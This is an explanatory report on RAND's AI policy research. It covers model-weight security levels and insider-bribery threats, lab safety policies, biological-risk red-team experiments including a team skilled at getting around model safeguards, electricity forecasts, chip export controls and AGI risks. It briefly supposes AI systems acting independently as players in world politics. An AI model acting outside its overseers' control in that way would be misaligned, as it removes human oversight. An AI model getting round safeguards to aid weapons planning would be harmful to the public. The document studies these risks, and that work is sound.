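A laboratory at SL2 should be able to stop one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. A criminal group that decides to rob it has ten people and $1 million, and can wait for months. The group can also do things the lone hacker can't. For bribing an employee, experts gave the SL2 attacker a score of 1 and the group a 4, which means a 60 to 80 percent chance of success at a company with basic security.

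If the group pays a researcher who already has access to the weights to steal them, most of the laboratory's defenses won't stop the theft. The guards let the researcher in, the login is genuine, and encryption doesn't help because the researcher has permission to use the file. The laboratory logs access and monitors copies of the weights, but SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and the security team may learn of the theft only when it reads the log.

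SL3 would make this much harder. Fewer people could access the weights, and they would do so through software designed to prevent copying. Sensitive actions would need approval from more than one person, and staff and automated systems would watch for unusual behavior. The group would probably have to corrupt several people or combine the bribe with another kind of attack.

*Securing AI Model Weights* does not estimate the cost of this step, which requires a larger security team, an insider-threat program and an elite outside team to test the laboratory's defenses. Researchers also lose direct access to the model they are studying and have to wait for approvals. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The report's response is that better interfaces would let more people use a model without being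 able to steal it.

### Weak points

The scores are expert judgments. The experts broadly accepted the defenses for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about defense against states. Some thought SL3 would already be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues described their scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. They also suspected that the scores were too low, since the national security experts told them that most of the advanced state attacks those experts knew of had never become public.

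The scoring rule treats a route as closed to an attacker if one attempt has up to a 20 percent chance of working, but ten independent attempts at 10 percent each would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. *Securing AI Model Weights* acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, and estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. Several layers of defense help, but a laboratory that installs everything on the SL4 list still does not know how likely it is to keep its weights for a year.

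AI is also changing what attackers can do. In July 2026, Nevo told RAND that models able to run a complete cyberattack for someone with no skill might spread within a year. The five classes are defined by capability, so an amateur with such a model would count as a more serious attacker. But a company that chose SL2 because it expected only small-time criminals would have to reconsider that choice.

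The security levels are no use for models that a developer publishes openly, because there is nothing left to steal. The report excluded these models and said only that the decision to publish should depend on the risks. Its framework is meant to show what protection against a given attacker requires, and it leaves companies and governments to decide whether a model is worth the cost.

### What developers did with the levels

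METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 11 of the 12 developers with published safety policies had included protection for model weights by December 2025. That shows wide agreement that weights need securing, but a policy can cover weight security without using RAND's scale.

Google has tied its policy closely to the scale. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its safety framework that February, and the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines them by reference to RAND's. It recommends a level for each dangerous capability a model might reach:

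- **SL2 plus extra measures** for a model that could add substantially to the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. The additions cover insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states.
- **SL3** for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research.
- **SL4** for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

The first of these is a recent change. Google recommended plain SL2 for misuse risks until version 3.1 of its framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update.

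Google justifies stopping there in the biological case by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. This argument holds only if whoever does steal the weights keeps them private, since a skilled group could put the model online, where those people could get it. On cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but thinks that automated defenses could limit the damage and that higher security would hold back innovation too much.

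Google adopted RAND's goals but explicitly did not adopt the lists of concrete defenses. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher standard for the whole industry but does not promise that Anthropic will meet it. It calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic commits on its own to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

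GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier, firmer policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise the least careful developers would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if the recommendations are what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

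Google makes a similar point about collective action, and it is partly right about theft. Guarding one model achieves little if a thief can get an equally capable one from another company. But the argument is weakest for the company with the most capable model, since a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

AI companies' documents support a more modest claim than RAND's statement in July 2026 that Nevo's work on model weights had "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs." RAND's levels are now a common way to describe how strong security should be, and Google calls RAND's framework "the most useful reference in this area" even for risks it was not designed for. But in its own framework, Google recommends levels for future models without saying which one its systems meet today, and Anthropic describes its protections on a different scale. Future of Life Institute's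 *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a review of company safety practices, likewise noted a framework that named SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures behind them.

The 2024 report warned against using the levels as a standard. Some laboratories may follow its detailed lists internally without saying so, because publishing defenses helps attackers, and outsiders would have no way to check.

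### Research secrets and the limits of guarding weights

A developer can secure its weights and still lose the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026, extends the framework to these ideas. Nevo is one of its six authors, but Alstott is not. CAST produced the report with funding from RAND's own income and philanthropic donations.

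An algorithmic insight is a technique that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, these techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who missed two years of insights would need about eight times as much computing power to keep up, so stealing the insights could be as valuable as acquiring a large stock of chips.

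Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights can be lost and set out five matching levels of protection. Their main remedy is to divide up information so that few people know everything. The top two levels could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication and vetting staff to government standards, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich's team expects security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, and a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights but only level 2 on its insights.

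Secrecy also loses value over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a new capability. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Some will eventually be able to build what they once would have had to steal, so even perfect protection of the weights would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

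## Studies of biological risk, electricity, chips and general intelligence

Alstott discussed how facts can shape technology policy in an October 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. The podcast page calls him "the fairy godfather of DC AI policy", which doesn't distinguish his own research from his center's. His SCAI biography describes TASP's work as "policy R&D". Four projects illustrate this work, and Alstott did not write the main study in any of them.

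### Biological weapons

RAND published the results of its experiment on AI and biological attacks in January 2024, four months after Alstott told the Senate that existing models could already assist such attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no measurable effect from using AI.

Their study was a red-team exercise, in which people play attackers to find out what a system would let them do. Twelve three-person teams of researchers each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

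Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They debated their scores for two days before submitting final ones. A plan's overall score, which the researchers called its viability, was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, or the square root of their product. This gives a plan that is strong on only one side a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

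| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Model A and internet | 3.64 | 0.12 higher | 0.87 |
| Model B and internet | 2.96 | 0.56 lower | 0.25 |
| Both models combined | 3.30 | 0.22 lower | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. No team, with or without a model, produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory.

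With only 12 teams, however, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the data are still compatible with a modest benefit from AI. Walsh (2024) made the general point that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. But the RAND teams with AI scored slightly lower on average, so a larger experiment with the same averages would have shown that the models made the plans worse.

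The models' safeguards also affected the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The experiment therefore tested models as companies had released them, and is weaker evidence of what they could do without safeguards. RAND also added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, whose plan scored highest, at 5.24. But chat logs and interviews suggested that this team did well because it read the academic literature carefully. The team also skipped the formal scoring meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other teams that knew little about biology or language models scored among the three lowest, despite having a model to help them. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had AI.

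Users' opinions of a model were a poor guide to whether it helped. One team said it had gotten the information it needed from Model B, but then received the lowest score of the 12.

The study does not strictly contradict Alstott's testimony, because a model can give some assistance without improving a whole plan enough for experts to notice. But he had told the Senate that the danger was already present, and RAND's best evidence at the time did not support that. The study covered planning but not laboratory work, which the researchers expected to be harder still. They also did not measure how far the models were from being useful, so officials could not tell from the result how long it would hold.

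Mouton and colleagues thanked Alstott for "overseeing the portfolio" that included the research. RAND lists the study under its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, not TASP, and ran the experiment with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that supplied 18 of the 45 team members. Donations to RAND helped pay for the study, yet its result weakened a claim Alstott had made to Congress. That is some evidence against the charge that donors controlled RAND's findings.

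### Later evidence on biology

RAND's next studies tested narrower skills on newer models. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. The models gave relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous check of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. Good written instructions also don't show that a beginner could carry out the procedure.

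Many biosecurity experts believe that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) thought that the need for tacit knowledge was overrated. They cited a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to document laboratory methods in virology. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon.

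This is much closer to Alstott's 2023 position, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group working without AI, and an accurate answer is only part of a successful project. RAND published their paper in a series for perspectives on policy issues. The models they questioned were also a year newer than those in the red-team study, so even if their conclusion is right for 2024, it doesn't show that Alstott was right in 2023.

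In a 2026 RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents, which can operate other software, on specialized biology programs that normally take expertise to use. The agents could choose a tool and begin working with it, which could make these programs accessible to more people. The researchers did not show that the agents could design anything dangerous, and they called for tests of that ability.

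By then, many of the older tests had become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for questions that could still distinguish one model from another. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model 4 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98 percent of the time and a model 5 units above does so 99 percent of the time, so the question hardly distinguishes them. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks had stopped being informative in this way. Recent progress was concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk, though that link is still theoretical.

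Outside RAND, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better work with the models' help. The 2024 null result therefore no longer describes current models, though it was a fair finding about the ones it tested.

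Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on safeguards, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about models from 2024, unless Guerra meant thresholds more demanding than the ability to guide a motivated user.

Guerra's report proposes nine measures to restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse and deter attackers. One idea is tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists, but not the general public, use the most sensitive biological data. Such limits could slow medical research, since much of that data is now open. The ideas were discussed earlier, at a January 2026 workshop in Washington that CAST held with the organization Helena. *Building Resilience Against Artificial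 Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) contains the workshop's proceedings.

None of these later papers lists Alstott as an author, and most appeared after TASP had merged into CAST. They were meant to help officials and AI companies decide which models need safeguards and what those should be. The closest thing to a record of official use is about Canary, a project CAST runs with METR. RAND's *Canary* says the project aims to test models before release, and quotes Matheny calling it RAND's first to assess frontier systems "while still in development". The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) says the two partners have enabled government bodies to assess risks and have evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Audacious Project funds Canary, and it doesn't name the government bodies or any decision that followed.

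### Electricity

Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim wrote TASP's best-known forecast, *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, in January 2025. They extrapolated the growth in AI chip supply to estimate the total power that data centers would need, and the growth in training compute to estimate the power a single large training run would need.

A RAND newsletter summarized the estimates as 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025 alone (more than all of Utah has), 68 gigawatts in total by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim also estimated that one training run might need 1 gigawatt at a single site by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030.

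The three totals fit a single growth rate of about 69 percent a year. Growing from 68 to 327 gigawatts in three years requires that rate. Working backward from 68 at the same rate gives about 14 gigawatts for 2024 and 24 for 2025, an increase of 10. Small changes in the rate have very large effects by the end of the decade. The table starts from the implied 24 gigawatts in 2025 and applies slower rates after that.

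| Annual growth after 2025 | Power needed in 2027 | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 69 percent (RAND's trend) | 68 GW | 327 GW |
| 50 percent | 54 GW | 181 GW |
| 34 percent (half RAND's rate) | 43 GW | 103 GW |
| 20 percent | 34 GW | 59 GW |

Halving the growth rate cuts the 2030 figure by more than two-thirds but the 2027 figure by only about a third. A government planning power lines for 2027 could therefore use the forecast with some confidence, while the 2030 figure is better understood as what would happen if nothing slowed growth. Growth may well slow, because a shortage of electricity would stop companies from installing the chips.

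Other forecasters expected much less. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Capacity has to be higher than average use, but this explains only part of the gap.

It is too early to say who was right, since the first of RAND's headline totals is for 2027. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors technological innovation, argues that data centers are not among the three largest drivers of rising global electricity demand. That can be true even if AI's share is growing rapidly, because the world has more than 9,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and 68 gigawatts would be under 1 percent of it. ITIF also argues that electricity use is a problem only when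 it raises household bills, makes the grid less reliable or harms the environment.

RAND worried that if American companies could not get power at home, they might build abroad, where the United States would have less control over the chips and model weights might be easier to steal. It meant the forecast to inform decisions about permits, and suggested simplifying them for power plants, transmission lines and data centers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers and the energy infrastructure that serves them. The order matches RAND's advice, but the industry had been asking for the same thing, and there is no public evidence that the forecast influenced the order. Alstott's role was to direct the center that produced the forecast.

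### Chips

Heim also led TASP's research on computing power and became one of the most prominent defenders of American export controls on AI chips. In a May 2025 RAND commentary, he expected Chinese models to keep coming close to American ones, but argued that America's more lasting advantage was its total computing power. A country with more chips can serve more users, run more AI agents and carry out more experiments, even if its best model is only slightly better. Heim thought people were wrong to judge the controls, as they often do, by whether Chinese companies can build good models.

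This argument became stronger as models began to use more computing power on each answer by reasoning at length before replying. Heim discussed that change and the mixed record of export controls with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age*.

The H20 shows why the change matters. Nvidia designed the chip for China to fall below the American limits, which were based mainly on computing speed. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, a leading chip that the US had banned from sale to China, so it is poor for training a frontier model. But it is quite good for running one because it moves data from memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work.

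In April 2025, the Trump administration required a license for H20 sales to China, which in effect stopped them. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. By Heim's reasoning, allowing the sales was a mistake, and the fee did not fix it because China would still get the computing power.

Nvidia and some administration officials argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. They said Huawei would use the revenue to improve its products, and Chinese developers would stop writing software for American chips. They preferred to keep China dependent on American chips a step or two behind the best.

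The disagreement is mainly about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could make enough chips for everyone, a ban would mostly cost Nvidia money. But Chinese factories could not meet demand in 2025, so each imported chip was likely to add to China's total. The argument about dependence also assumes that Beijing would accept it. After the August deal, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that China meant to build up its own industry whether or not it could buy American chips.

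The US then loosened its controls further. In December 2025, Trump said he would let China buy the H200, which has the computing speed of the H100 and more memory, in exchange for a 25 percent share of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to permit the sales. Congress has been less willing to loosen the controls. The US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* contrasts Trump's "more transactional approach" with Congress's firm stance on Chinese access to advanced chips, including its recent work on a bill called the MATCH Act.

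On the clearest decision this research addressed, the government did the opposite of what Heim's argument implied. In his 2023 testimony, Alstott had treated chips as the practical place to begin oversight, so he probably supported this line of work, but Heim made the public case for it.

### General intelligence

TASP's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative worked on a problem that was further off . Jim Mitre and Joel Predd laid out its agenda in February 2025 in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They treated AGI as plausible but uncertain, and thought it could cause five kinds of trouble:

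- **Wonder weapons.** The first country to get AGI might use it to develop a decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to respond.
- **Shifts in power.** AGI might change the balance between countries more gradually, through their economies, armed forces or societies.
- **Weapons for nonexperts.** A model might guide people without training through the steps of making a weapon of mass destruction.
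- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems might act independently enough to become players in world politics themselves.
- **Instability.** Countries might grow more hostile as they race for AGI, whether or not anyone succeeds in building it.

Mitre and Predd's most useful point is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A government that fears a rival's wonder weapon will want to develop AGI as fast as possible, but rushing increases the instability and leaves less time to make the systems controllable. Anyone who proposes a strategy for AGI should therefore have to explain how it would affect all five problems.

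The list does not include the likelihood of each problem, and the evidence for them is uneven. RAND has run experiments on whether AI helps nonexperts make weapons. Wonder weapons are much more speculative, and a government that took them too seriously could start the race that Mitre and Predd warned about. RAND examined such races in a set of papers published in 2025 with Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

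Alstott's part in this project is the hardest to judge. The initiative belonged to the center he directed, but Mitre, the vice president in charge of the whole division, ranked above him. The paper was meant for officials who would have to write an American strategy for AGI before knowing whether or when AGI would arrive. No public document shows that they used the five problems to write one.
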